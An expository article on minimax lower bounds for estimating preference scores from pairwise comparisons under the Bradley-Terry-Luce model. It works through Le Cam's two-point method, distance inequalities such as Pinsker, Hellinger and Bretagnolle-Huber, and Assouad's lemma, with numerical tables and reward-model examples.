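# Minimax lower bounds for learning preference scores from comparisons, and how Assouad's lemma proves them

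## What is estimated, and what does a minimax lower bound say?

In preference learning, people repeatedly choose between two options, and a statistical procedure uses their choices to estimate a numerical score for each option. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical form in 1927, and researchers have since applied it to sports teams, consumer products and, more recently, the responses of language models. A minimax lower bound is a theorem that no procedure using n comparisons can guarantee an expected error below a certain size.

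### From one choice to a score

Suppose a person asks a chatbot a question, reads two responses, A and B, and picks A. The recorded choice is one comparison. It provides at most one bit of information and doesn't show whether A seemed slightly better or far better. The same person might pick B next week, so a usable model of choice has to use probabilities.

The usual one starts from random utility. Each option has a fixed score, s(A) or s(B), and at the moment of choosing a random disturbance adds itself to each. The person picks whichever total is larger. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give the standard result for disturbances that are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) of scale σ:

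P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))/σ))

This is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used it in 1952 in the form u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), with positive strengths u, and R. Duncan Luce derived that form from axioms about choice in 1959. It agrees with the score version if the score is σ times the logarithm of the strength. Replacing the Gumbel disturbances with normal ones gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which behaves similarly. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) covers both models by writing the probability as F(score gap/σ), where F is any curve from 0 to 1 with F(t) = 1 − F(−t).

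The formula depends on the scores only through their gap, s(A) − s(B). The log-odds of choosing A equal this gap divided by the noise scale σ. The table lists the probabilities for some gaps. Its last column gives the variance of one vote, where a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0.

| Score gap ÷ σ | Odds of A over B | Probability p of choosing A | Variance of one vote, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
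| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 0.525 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.622 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 20.1 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

The curve flattens quickly as the gap grows. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 3 to 5 adds only 4. Large gaps are hard to measure because nearly every vote goes the same way whatever the exact gap is.

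The better option almost always wins when σ is near zero, and its chance of winning falls towards 1/2 as σ grows. Doubling both σ and all the scores leaves every probability unchanged, so votes alone cannot determine the scale of the scores. Li and Xu, like most authors, treat σ as known, and they set it to 1 in item ranking.

### What comparisons leave undetermined, and what a linear score covers

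Scores of 1 and 0 give the same vote probabilities as scores of 101 and 100. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so no number of comparisons can reveal the constant. Researchers fix it by convention, most often by requiring the scores to sum to zero. With d items, that leaves d − 1 free numbers instead of d, which hardly matters for the results that follow. A reward model (a model trained on comparisons to give each response a score) has the same ambiguity, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

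Most of the theory works with a linear score. Each option x has a list of d known features, φ(x), and its score is the weighted sum

s(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_d φ_d(x)

in which only the weights θ are unknown. This one form covers two problems that look quite different. In item ranking there is one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, so that the weights simply are the scores. In a reward model the features of a prompt and response can be the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer. Yao and colleagues use this second reading, with the features held fixed. They note that developers may train the features too, so the linear model is a simplification of practice.

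For a linear score, the gap between A and B is the sum of the feature differences φ(A) − φ(B), weighted by θ. Estimating θ from comparisons is therefore ordinary logistic regression on those differences, as Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out. Any feature with the same value for every option cancels in the subtraction, which is the shift ambiguity again.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The estimation problem here is the second step, but its errors affect the third.

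### Loss, risk and the order of play

An estimator is any rule that turns n comparisons into estimated weights, such as maximum likelihood, a neural network or a guess. The loss measures how bad one estimate is. It is usually the squared error, the sum of (estimate − truth)² over the d weights. Yao and colleagues prefer the squared error in the score gap, averaged over the pairs compared, which does not penalise errors that leave the score gap of every compared pair unchanged.

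Votes are random, so the loss is random too. The risk of an estimator T at true weights θ, written R(T, θ), is its expected loss when θ generates the votes. Risk depends on the truth, which makes it awkward to compare estimators. A rule that ignores the data and always reports zero has no error at all if the truth happens to be zero. One way out is to judge each estimator by its worst-case risk, the largest value of R(T, θ) over all the θ under consideration. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve:

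minimax risk = inf over T of [ sup over θ of R(T, θ) ]

Here "inf" and "sup" are careful versions of "smallest" and "largest", for cases where no single estimator or parameter attains the extreme.

Statisticians describe minimax risk as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent called "nature". The learner first commits to an estimator. Nature sees it and picks the true scores on which it does worst. The votes are then drawn at random according to those scores, and nature cannot influence the draw. The order of moves matters because if nature went first, the learner could choose the estimator that always reports the known true scores, and the risk would be zero.

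*Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) describes a version that is easier for the learner, in which the opponent picks a prior, a probability distribution over possible truths. The learner does best with the Bayes estimator, which has the lowest average risk under that prior. Any estimator's average risk is at most its maximum risk, so the lowest average risk is at most the minimax risk. Every prior therefore gives a lower bound on the minimax risk, and the skill is in finding a prior that makes the problem hard.

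Useful theorems cap the score gaps between compared options, because large gaps are hard to tell apart from votes. At a gap of 10σ, a thousand votes are unanimous about 96% of the time, and at 20σ they are unanimous almost always. Whatever gap an estimator reports after unanimous votes, the true gap could be much larger. Li and Xu prove more generally that, for any fixed number of comparisons, the worst-case squared error of every estimator grows without bound as the allowed range of scores widens.

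A performance guarantee gives an upper bound on one estimator's risk that holds at every allowed truth. A minimax lower bound applies to all estimators. Each has at least that much risk at some allowed truth, which may differ from one estimator to another. A reward model can therefore have error below the lower bound on a particular dataset without contradicting it. If the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, no other estimator can improve on the worst-case risk by more than that factor.

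### One case with an exact answer

The exact minimax risk is rarely known, but it is known for the simplest preference problem. In this problem, we show the same pair n times, count X votes for A, and estimate the probability p that A wins. The natural estimator, the vote share X/n, is unbiased. Its risk is p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n).

Hoff's notes show how to do slightly better. Add a imaginary votes to each side before taking the share, which gives (X + a)/(n + 2a). The variance and the squared bias of this estimator add up to a risk of

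[a² + (n − 4a²) p(1 − p)] / (n + 2a)²

The choice a = √n/2 removes the term that depends on p. The risk is then the same at every p:

1 / (4(1 + √n)²)

The estimator (X + a)/(n + 2a) is also the Bayes estimator for the beta prior with both parameters equal to √n/2, so no estimator has a lower average risk under that prior. An estimator with a lower maximum risk would also have a lower average risk, so no estimator has a smaller worst case.

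| Votes n | Worst-case risk of the vote share | Minimax risk | Square root of the minimax risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.0069 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.000025 | 0.0000245 | 0.005 |

After a single vote for A, the vote share is 1 and the minimax estimate is 0.75, which most people would find more sensible. With 10,000 votes, the two rules give nearly the same estimate. With 100 votes, the minimax rule has the smaller risk when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and the plain vote share has the smaller risk outside that range. Which rule is minimax depends on the loss. Hoff shows that the plain vote share becomes minimax if we divide the squared error by p(1 − p), which gives more weight to errors on lopsided pairs.

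### Why the Cramér-Rao bound is not enough

Under the Cramér-Rao bound, an older and better-known limit on accuracy, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least the inverse of the Fisher information. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated datasets equals the true value. The Fisher information is the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, so the more sharply the likelihood peaks, the more precisely the parameter can be estimated.

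For the probability p, the Cramér-Rao bound after n votes is p(1 − p)/n, which is exactly the risk of the vote share. At p = 1/2, the minimax estimator has a slightly smaller risk. This is possible because the bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and the minimax estimator is biased towards 1/2.

The restriction to unbiased estimators is more serious for score gaps. With σ = 1, one comparison has Fisher information p(1 − p) about the gap (the last column of the first table), so the Cramér-Rao bound is 4/n for an evenly matched pair and about 22/n at a gap of 3. But no unbiased estimator of the gap exists, because the average of any estimator based on n votes is a polynomial in p, and the log-odds of p is not. Li and Xu therefore state their Cramér-Rao bound for estimators that are unbiased at one particular truth and, to first order, near it. They then prove minimax bounds, which need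 no such condition. With enough comparisons and a fixed range of scores, the two kinds of bound depend on the choice of pairs in the same way, up to constant factors. The Cramér-Rao calculation is therefore a good guide to the size of the answer, but a minimax argument is needed to show that biased estimators can't do much better in the worst case.

A biased estimator can look better than it is if its error is checked at only one true parameter value. Hoff's example is the Hodges estimator, for the mean of n normal observations. It equals the sample average unless that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it equals zero. If the true mean is zero, its error is almost zero for large n, but it does badly when the true mean is slightly away from zero. Worst-case risk takes these nearby means into account, and the ratio of the estimator's worst-case risk to that of the sample average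 grows without limit as n increases.

### What a rate of 1/n means

Except in a few cases where the exact risk is known, theorists find only the rate at which the risk falls as n grows. A quantity is O(1/n) if it is at most some constant times 1/n, Ω(1/n) if it is at least some positive constant times 1/n, and Θ(1/n) if both hold. Theorists write upper bounds on risk with O and lower bounds with Ω. The exact risk 1/(4(1 + √n)²) is Θ(1/n), since it always lies between 1/(16n) and 1/(4n).

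With d unknown weights, the rate becomes Θ(d/n), which Yao and colleagues cite as the established minimax rate for linear scores under their averaged loss. This rate treats the noise scale and the range of scores as constants. Twice as many features then require about twice as many comparisons for the same error. The notation omits the constant factor, so a developer cannot work out how many labels to buy from the rate alone.

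A lower bound of order 1/n falls to zero as n grows, so it limits how fast an estimator can learn but not how accurate it can eventually become. Errors from a wrong model of the judges, by contrast, can remain however many votes come in. The bound is on the squared error, and a squared error of order 1/n means a typical error of order 1/√n. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For an evenly matched pair, 100 votes leave a typical error of about 0.05 in the probability, or about 0.2σ in the score gap. Getting the gap to within 0.02σ takes about 10,000 votes on that pair.

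## Why can n comparisons not separate two close scores?

If votes have nearly the same distribution under two different score gaps, any estimator will often be wrong at one of them. The statistician Lucien Le Cam turned this observation into the two-point method, a general way of proving lower bounds on the minimax risk at a given n. A single pair of options is enough to show how it works.

Suppose judges compare A and B n times, with scores in units of the noise scale (σ = 1), and the learner knows the size t of the gap s(A) − s(B) but not its sign. Knowing t makes the problem easier, so any error that remains is also present when t is unknown. With t = 0.1, A wins 52.5% of votes if the gap is positive and 47.5% if it is negative. In 100 votes the expected counts for A are 52.5 and 47.5, but chance alone moves the count by about 5 either way. A count of 51 favours the positive gap by odds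 of only 1.22 to 1.

### The two errors of a test

Let P be the distribution of the n votes when the gap is t, and Q their distribution when it is −t. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of [P(E) − Q(E)]

An event is any set of possible vote records, such as those in which A wins more than half the votes. TV is 0 if P and Q are identical, and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. The event whose probability differs most between P and Q is the set of records more probable under P than under Q, so TV also equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all records x.

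A test is a rule that reads the votes and answers either "t" or "−t". Let E be the set of records on which it answers "t". When the gap is t, the test errs with probability 1 − P(E). When the gap is −t, it errs with probability Q(E). The two error probabilities add up to

1 − P(E) + Q(E) = 1 − [P(E) − Q(E)] ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

because no event has a larger difference than TV. The textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), *Information Theory*, also shows that the best test attains this bound, by always answering with the candidate that makes the votes more probable. For one pair, that test is majority vote.

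With 100 votes and t = 0.1, TV is 0.38, so the two error probabilities of any test add up to at least 0.62. Majority vote, with a coin toss for ties, is wrong 31% of the time under either candidate. Ignoring the votes gives a sum of 1, so 100 votes reduce the total error by at most 38%.

### From an estimator to a test

Now let T be any estimator of the gap. It becomes a test if we answer "t" when T is positive and "−t" otherwise. If the true gap is t and this test errs, then T is zero or negative, so it misses the truth by at least t and its squared error is at least t². The same holds with the signs reversed. Therefore

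R(T, t) ≥ t² × P(test errs) and R(T, −t) ≥ t² × Q(test errs)

The larger of the two risks is at least half their sum, and the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV. This gives Le Cam's bound for one score gap:

worst-case risk of T ≥ (t²/2) × [1 − TV(P, Q)]

The argument only requires T to output a number, so T may even depend on the value of t. The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so it is also a lower bound on the minimax risk, as long as the allowed range of gaps includes t and −t. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) proves the same step for parameters of any dimension. In that case, the test picks the candidate nearer to the estimate, and by the triangle inequality a wrong pick means an error of at least half the distance between the candidates.

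A larger t makes confusing the candidates a bigger error, but also makes it less likely. The strongest lower bound comes from the largest t at which n votes still can't reliably separate the candidates, and finding that t requires a bound on TV after n votes.

### Why TV needs help from other distances

For one vote, TV is p − (1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning under the gap t. This equals tanh(t/2), the hyperbolic tangent, which is at most t/2 and close to it for small t. TV has no such simple formula for n votes. A second vote doesn't change TV, because if it agrees with the first, the best guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel and any guess is right half the time. Polyanskiy and Wu connect this lack of change to herding in economics, where people copy earlier choices.

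For independent votes, TV after n votes is at most n times TV after one. This bound is far too loose, because it guarantees that TV is below 1/2 only if t is at most about 1/n, and the resulting floor is 1/(4n²) instead of one of order 1/n. Better floors come from distances that can be bounded more tightly for independent votes, together with inequalities that convert those bounds into bounds on TV.

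**KL divergence.** The KL divergence of P from Q is the expected log-likelihood ratio when P generates the data:

KL(P‖Q) = expected value under P of log[P(x)/Q(x)]

The probabilities of independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the KL divergence of n votes is n times that of one. For one vote the log-likelihood ratio is t if A wins and −t if B wins. Since A wins with probability p under P,

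KL for one vote = tp − t(1 − p) = t(2p − 1) = t tanh(t/2) ≤ t²/2

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

To prove the inequality, suppose an event has probability a under P and b under Q. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is the integral of (a − u)/(u(1 − u)) as u runs from b to a. Since u(1 − u) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². Recording only whether the event happened can't increase the KL divergence, so the KL divergence between P and Q is also at least 2(a − b)². Choosing the event with the largest difference gives the inequality.

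**The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality.** Pinsker's bound is useless once the KL divergence reaches 2, because TV never exceeds 1 anyway. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber found a bound in the late 1970s that always stays below 1:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Rogers proves the closely related result that the larger of the two error probabilities is at least e^(−n·KL)/4, where KL is the divergence for one vote. This form is better when errors must be rare. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses it to show that an estimator can pick the right candidate with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases only if n·KL is at least log(1/(4δ)).

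For gaps of ±0.1, the Bretagnolle-Huber bound is at least 644 votes when δ = 1% and about 2,490 when δ is one in a million. The bound from Pinsker's inequality never exceeds about 400 votes here, however small δ is. Majority vote needs about 2,160 votes for δ = 1% and 9,000 for one in a million, which is three to four times the Bretagnolle-Huber bound.

**Hellinger distance.** The squared Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities:

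H²(P, Q) = sum over x of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 2 − 2ρ, where ρ = sum over x of √(P(x)Q(x))

The overlap ρ is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no outcomes, and it multiplies over independent votes. One vote has ρ = 2√(p(1 − p)) = 1/cosh(t/2), so n votes have ρ = 1/cosh(t/2)ⁿ. Hellinger distance bounds TV from both sides:

1 − ρ ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

KL divergence can't provide such a lower bound on TV, since it can be very large while TV is small. Polyanskiy and Wu use the two-sided bound to find when n samples begin to separate two distributions. TV goes to 0 if H² for one sample is much smaller than 1/n, and to 1 if it is much larger. For one vote, H² is about t²/4, so the critical gap is of order 1/√n. A better inequality therefore couldn't raise the minimax lower bound from this argument above order 1/n.

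Hellinger distance also works when an outcome is possible under one candidate and impossible under the other, which can make the KL divergence infinite. Polyanskiy and Wu's example is a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown endpoint. H² then grows in proportion to the change in the endpoint, so the lower bound on squared error is of order 1/n². Using the largest observation as the estimate attains that rate. In the BTL model, both outcomes of a vote are always possible and H² grows with the square of the gap, so the lower bound is of order 1/n.

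The table compares the three upper bounds with the exact TV for gaps of ±0.1.

| Votes n | Exact TV | Hellinger bound | Pinsker bound | Bretagnolle-Huber bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.382 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 400 | 0.682 | 0.795 | 0.9996 | 0.930 |
| 1,600 | 0.955 | 0.991 | above 1 | 0.9998 |

The Hellinger bound is the closest in every row. Pinsker's is nearly as good at 100 votes, where the candidates are still hard to separate, which is the range that matters for a lower bound. It is also easier to use, because the KL divergences of different comparisons add up. Most proofs for preference scores therefore start with KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality.

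### The floor for one score gap

The KL divergence of n votes is at most nt²/2, so by Pinsker's inequality TV is at most t√n/2. Putting this into Le Cam's bound gives

worst-case risk ≥ (t²/2) × (1 − t√n/2)

With t = 1/√n, the total variation distance is at most 1/2 and the lower bound is 1/(4n). The lower bound is largest at t = 4/(3√n), where it is 8/(27n), or about 0.296/n. A noise scale of σ instead of 1 multiplies both bounds by σ².

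For n = 100, the simpler floor is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05 in the log-odds. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) reports the gap that makes the observed votes most probable. For large n, as Li and Xu recall, its variance is close to the Cramér-Rao bound, which is 4/n for an evenly matched pair. Its standard error after 100 votes is therefore about 0.2, four times the typical error at the floor, and the ratio stays at four as n grows.

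### Where the constant goes

The difference comes entirely from the proof of the lower bound, not from the MLE. For smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, a theorem in Polyanskiy and Wu shows that the minimax squared error for large n approaches 1/n times the largest inverse Fisher information in the allowed range. For gaps in a narrow band around zero, that is about 4/n, so the best lower bound above, 0.296/n, is too low by a factor of 13.5. The table shows the loss at each step. The last three rows are for large n.

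| How the floor is derived | Floor, multiplied by n |
|---|---|
| Test, Pinsker's inequality, t = 1/√n | 0.25 |
| Test, Pinsker's inequality, best t | 0.296 |
| No test, Pinsker's inequality, best t | 0.593 |
| No test, exact TV, best t | 1.33 |
| Exact average risk over the two candidates, best t | 1.92 |
| Smooth prior over a range of gaps | 4 |

Reducing estimation to a test makes the lower bound half as large as it could be. The test counts only sign errors, but an estimate of zero is off by t for both candidates. For any estimate T, the sum (T − t)² + (T + t)² is at least 2t². If we weight each vote record by the smaller of its two probabilities, Le Cam's bound becomes t²(1 − TV), with no factor of 1/2. Hasegawa (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory in Thermodynamics*, derives this form of the bound for any loss that satisfies a relaxed triangle inequality. For the mean of n normal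 observations with variance v, Hasegawa gets a lower bound of 4v/(27n), while the Cramér-Rao bound is v/n. Near zero, estimating a score gap is like estimating a normal mean with v = 4, which gives 16/(27n), and 16/27 is the 0.593 in the table.

Pinsker's inequality weakens the bound by another factor of 2.2. For large n the vote count is nearly normal, and the exact TV allows a larger t, about 2.4/√n, before the candidates become easy to separate. Using TV also makes the bound slightly loose for squared error. If a fair coin decides between the two candidates, the Bayes estimator is the average of t and −t, weighted by their probabilities given the votes. Its exact risk gives a lower bound of 1.92/n at the best t.

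The last factor of two is lost because the argument uses only two candidates. An estimator that knows them can rule out every other value, which a real learner can't do. Polyanskiy and Wu recover the full constant with a smooth prior on an interval whose width shrinks like n^(−1/4). The interval is much wider than the typical error, so knowing the prior hardly helps, but narrow enough that the Fisher information barely changes across it. Their proof requires a smooth model and gives its constant only in the limit. The two-point method gives a looser constant, but it gets the rate right and holds at every n for which the two candidates are allowed.

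### Why two candidates are too few in d dimensions

Most preference problems have many unknown scores, and the two-point method then gives a lower bound that is too small by more than a constant factor. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, judges compare each pair n times, and the loss is the sum of the d squared errors. Votes on one pair give no information about the others, so the minimax risk grows in proportion to d, and is about 4d/n when all the gaps are near zero.

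Now take two candidate lists of gaps, (t₁, …, t_d) and its negative. The KL divergence adds over pairs as well as votes, so it is at most nL²/2, where L² = t₁² + … + t_d². Half the distance between the candidates is L. The earlier steps then give

worst-case risk ≥ (L²/2) × (1 − L√n/2)

This is the bound for one gap, with t replaced by L. Its maximum is again 0.296/n for every d. With 1,000 pairs, this lower bound is too small by a factor of 13,500.

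A sharper inequality would not help. Polyanskiy and Wu make the same comparison for a d-dimensional normal mean, using the exact total variation distance. Rotating the axes makes the two candidate means differ along only one axis, so the best two-point lower bound is the same as in one dimension.

With only two candidates, the learner has a single yes-or-no fact to find out, even if the candidates differ in all d gaps, and all dn votes are evidence about that fact. To keep it in doubt, a difference spread evenly over 1,000 pairs has to shrink to about 1/√(1000n) per pair. The 1,000 squared errors then add up to no more than the square of a single error of size 1/√n. A real learner, however, has d separate facts to find out, with only n votes on each. Assouad's lemma keeps them separate by allowing every combination of signs and applying a two-point argument to each gap.

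## What does Assouad's lemma say, and why is it true?

Assouad's lemma gives a lower bound on the minimax risk using a set of candidate parameters arranged like the corners of a cube. Each direction of the cube represents one fact the learner must determine, such as the sign of one score gap. The bound adds up the error that any estimator must make in each direction.

### The statement

Let b = (b₁, …, b_d) be a list of d signs, each +1 or −1. There are 2^d such lists. For each list b, we choose an allowed parameter θ_b and write P_b for the distribution of the data when θ_b is the true parameter. The Hamming distance d_H(b, b′) is the number of positions in which two lists differ. Two lists are neighbours if they differ in exactly one position.

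The version in Polyanskiy and Wu has two conditions, both on the loss ℓ. It must satisfy an approximate triangle inequality, which means that for some constant α, any two parameters θ and θ′ and any estimate T,

ℓ(θ, θ′) ≤ α × [ℓ(θ, T) + ℓ(θ′, T)]

The loss between two candidates must also grow at least in proportion to the number of signs in which they differ. For some β > 0 and all b and b′,

ℓ(θ_b, θ_b′) ≥ β × d_H(b, b′)

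Under these conditions,

minimax risk ≥ (βd/(4α)) × [1 − largest TV(P_b, P_b′) over all neighbours b, b′]

The constant β is the loss from one wrong sign, and d is the number of signs that can be wrong. The bracket measures how hard it is to tell neighbours apart, so the bound is useful only if their data distributions are close. The bound doesn't depend on how well the data separate candidates that differ in many signs.

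### A cube with three directions

Suppose there are three unrelated pairs of options with 100 votes on each, and every score gap is either 0.1 or −0.1 in units of the noise scale. The signs of the gaps, b₁, b₂ and b₃, give eight candidates. These are the corners of a cube if b₁ chooses left or right, b₂ front or back, and b₃ bottom or top. Moving along an edge changes exactly one sign. The cube has four edges in each direction, so 12 of the 28 pairs of corners are neighbours. The other 16 pairs are diagonals.

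| Pair of corners | Number of pairs | Squared distance | Votes that help to separate them | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along an edge (one sign differs) | 12 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Across a face (two signs differ) | 12 | 0.08 | 200 | 0.52 |
| Through the centre (all three differ) | 4 | 0.12 | 300 | 0.61 |

In d dimensions the cube has d × 2^(d−1) edges. With d = 10 that is 5,120 edges among 523,776 pairs of corners.

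Adding pairs of options makes opposite corners easier to separate but leaves neighbours as hard to separate as before. With 1,000 unrelated pairs and 100 votes on each, all 100,000 votes help to distinguish a corner from its opposite, and a test between them almost never errs. Two neighbours differ on only one pair, so only 100 votes help to distinguish them, and their TV is still 0.38.

### The proof

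The worst-case risk of any estimator T is at least its average risk over the 2^d corners, because a maximum is never below an average. We can therefore imagine that d fair coin tosses choose the true corner b.

Now turn the estimate into a list of signs by rounding it to the corner with the smallest loss, and call that list b̂. The two conditions on the loss give

β × d_H(b̂, b) ≤ ℓ(θ_b̂, θ_b) ≤ α × [ℓ(θ_b̂, T) + ℓ(θ_b, T)] ≤ 2α × ℓ(θ_b, T)

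The last step holds because θ_b̂ is the corner nearest to T, so its loss is no larger than the true corner's. The loss of T is therefore at least β/(2α) times the number of wrong signs in b̂.

The expected number of wrong signs is the sum, over the d positions, of the probability that b̂ has the wrong sign there. To bound this probability for position i, group the 2^d corners into 2^(d−1) pairs that differ only in position i. In the cube above, these are the four parallel edges in one direction. On each edge the i-th sign of b̂ acts as a test between the two ends. By the two-point bound, its two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV. Every corner has weight 1/2^d, so the probability of a wrong sign in position i is at least

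(1/2^d) × 2^(d−1) × [1 − largest neighbour TV] = ½ × [1 − largest neighbour TV]

Adding the d positions gives at least (d/2) × [1 − largest neighbour TV] wrong signs on average. Multiplying by β/(2α) gives the lemma.

The two-point bound applies to every test, including tests that use all the votes, so an estimator can't beat the bound by using votes on one pair to learn about another. Even given the other d − 1 signs, a test can't do better than TV allows.

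For the three pairs with 100 votes each, the expected number of wrong signs is at least 1.5 × 0.618, or about 0.93 out of three. Majority vote on each pair attains this bound, since it gets each sign wrong 31% of the time. If the final bound is looser than necessary, the looseness must therefore come from the step that converts wrong signs into loss.

### The constant for squared error

Squared error satisfies the approximate triangle inequality with α = 2, because (x − y)² is at most 2(x − z)² + 2(y − z)² for any three numbers. No smaller α works, so the ordinary triangle inequality (α = 1) fails. For example, −1 and 1 have squared distance 4, but each has squared distance only 1 from zero.

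If each coordinate of the candidates is t or −t, one different sign adds (2t)² to the squared distance, so β = 4t². The lemma then gives

minimax risk ≥ (dt²/2) × [1 − largest neighbour TV]

With d = 1, this is the two-point bound for a single score gap. For the three pairs, the bound is 0.015 × 0.618, or about 0.0093. For 1,000 such pairs, it is about 3.1.

For a cube with side length ε = 2t, the same bound has the factor ε²d/8, as in *Lecture-29*, a set of notes from the Indian Institute of Science. Polyanskiy and Wu's worked example on estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution has ε²d/4 instead. The larger factor doesn't follow from their theorem with α = 2, but a more direct argument shows it is correct for squared error.

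The direct argument omits the rounding step, as did the sharper two-point bound for one score gap. Squared error is a sum over coordinates. For any estimate of coordinate i, the squared errors at the two ends of an edge in direction i add up to at least 2t². Averaging over the edges gives a risk of at least t² × [1 − largest neighbour TV] per coordinate, which is twice the earlier bound.

For d unrelated pairs with n votes each, choosing the best side length and applying Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.296d/n with rounding and 0.593d/n without. The minimax risk is about 4d/n, so the bound with rounding is too low by a factor of 13.5, regardless of the number of pairs. For 1,000 pairs, the two-point bound was too low by a factor of 13,500.

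### From Assouad's note to the textbook form

Patrice Assouad published the lemma in 1983 in a short note, *Deux remarques sur l'estimation*. Statisticians adopted it for problems in which the unknown is a whole function. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam* (Yu, 1997) compares it with the two other standard methods on two problems involving smooth probability densities over the interval from 0 to 1. The first is to estimate the density itself, and the second is to estimate a single number, the integral of its squared derivative.

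To apply Assouad's lemma to a density, we first construct a list of coordinates, since a density has no natural one. We start from a flat density and add m small bumps side by side, each with a sign that determines whether it goes up then down or down then up. If the slope of the density can't exceed a fixed limit, a bump of width 1/m has a height of order 1/m at most. Reversing one bump changes the density by order 1/m across an interval of width 1/m, so the KL divergence between neighbours after n observations is of order n/m³. This stays bounded if m is of order n^(1/3). Each wrong sign adds an integrated squared error of order 1/m³, so the m bumps together give a lower bound of order 1/m², which is n^(−2/3). Polyanskiy and Wu confirm that this is the minimax rate for such densities. The bound falls more slowly than 1/n because the number of unknown signs grows with n.

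For estimating a single number, by contrast, Polyanskiy and Wu note that Le Cam's method is often effective even when the underlying parameter has many dimensions. In that case, the method has to compare two sets of parameters rather than two points.

Yu also showed how the methods are related. A blog post on the chapter, *paper a (long time period)* (2009), explains that Le Cam's lemma can prove Assouad's, and that Assouad's leads to Fano's method, which is based on identifying one of many well-separated parameters. Yu's form of Assouad's lemma assumes that the loss is a sum of d pseudo-distances, one for each direction. (A pseudo-distance obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero for two different parameters.) If neighbours in each direction are at least β apart in that direction's pseudo-distance, then

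minimax risk ≥ (βd/2) × [1 − largest neighbour TV]

This bound is twice the one Polyanskiy and Wu give for a loss with α = 1, again because no rounding is needed when the loss splits into coordinates. Their version applies to more losses because it only requires the loss between corners to grow with the Hamming distance.

Alexandre Tsybakov's textbook *Introduction to Nonparametric Estimation* (English edition, 2009) treats the number of wrong signs separately from the loss. Under its version of the lemma, any rule for guessing the signs has a worst-case expected Hamming distance of at least (d/2) × [1 − largest neighbour TV]. To bound the loss, one then works out how much each wrong sign adds to it. Li and Xu use the lemma this way for preference scores.

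### Other ways to measure how close neighbours are

The exact TV is rarely available, so proofs bound it using KL divergence or Hellinger distance. If the KL divergence between neighbours is at most K, Pinsker's inequality makes the bracket in the lemma at least 1 − √(K/2). The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality makes it at least e^(−K)/2, which stays positive however large K is. If the overlap ρ from the Hellinger distance is at least r for all neighbours, the bracket is at least 1 − √(1 − r²). In the example with three pairs, the floor is 0.0093 with the exact TV, 0.0079 with the Hellinger bound and 0.0075 with Pinsker's.

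Using the largest TV over all edges can also make the bound weaker than necessary. The proof needs only the average over the edges in each direction, as the intermediate steps in *Lecture-29* show. Suppose the three pairs have 100, 100 and 10,000 votes, with gaps of ±0.1 as before. The votes make the sign of the last gap almost certain, so the largest neighbour TV is close to 1 and the usual form of the lemma gives a floor of practically zero. If each direction keeps its own TV, only the last pair contributes almost nothing, and the floor is 0.0062.

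Averaging the data distributions before measuring TV gives an even stronger bound. For each direction, mix the distributions of all the corners on one face of the cube, do the same for the opposite face, and take the TV between the two mixtures. Polyanskiy and Wu's proof uses this quantity, which is never larger than the average TV over the edges in that direction. It can be much smaller when not knowing one sign makes it harder to infer another. Suppose that the data show only whether b₁ and b₂ agree. Changing either sign alone always changes the data, so neighbours have a TV of 1 and the usual lemma gives a lower bound of zero. But someone who doesn't know b₂ learns nothing about b₁, and vice versa. The two mixtures are therefore identical in each direction, and any estimator gets half of the signs wrong on average. TV between mixtures is usually much harder to calculate than TV between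 neighbours.

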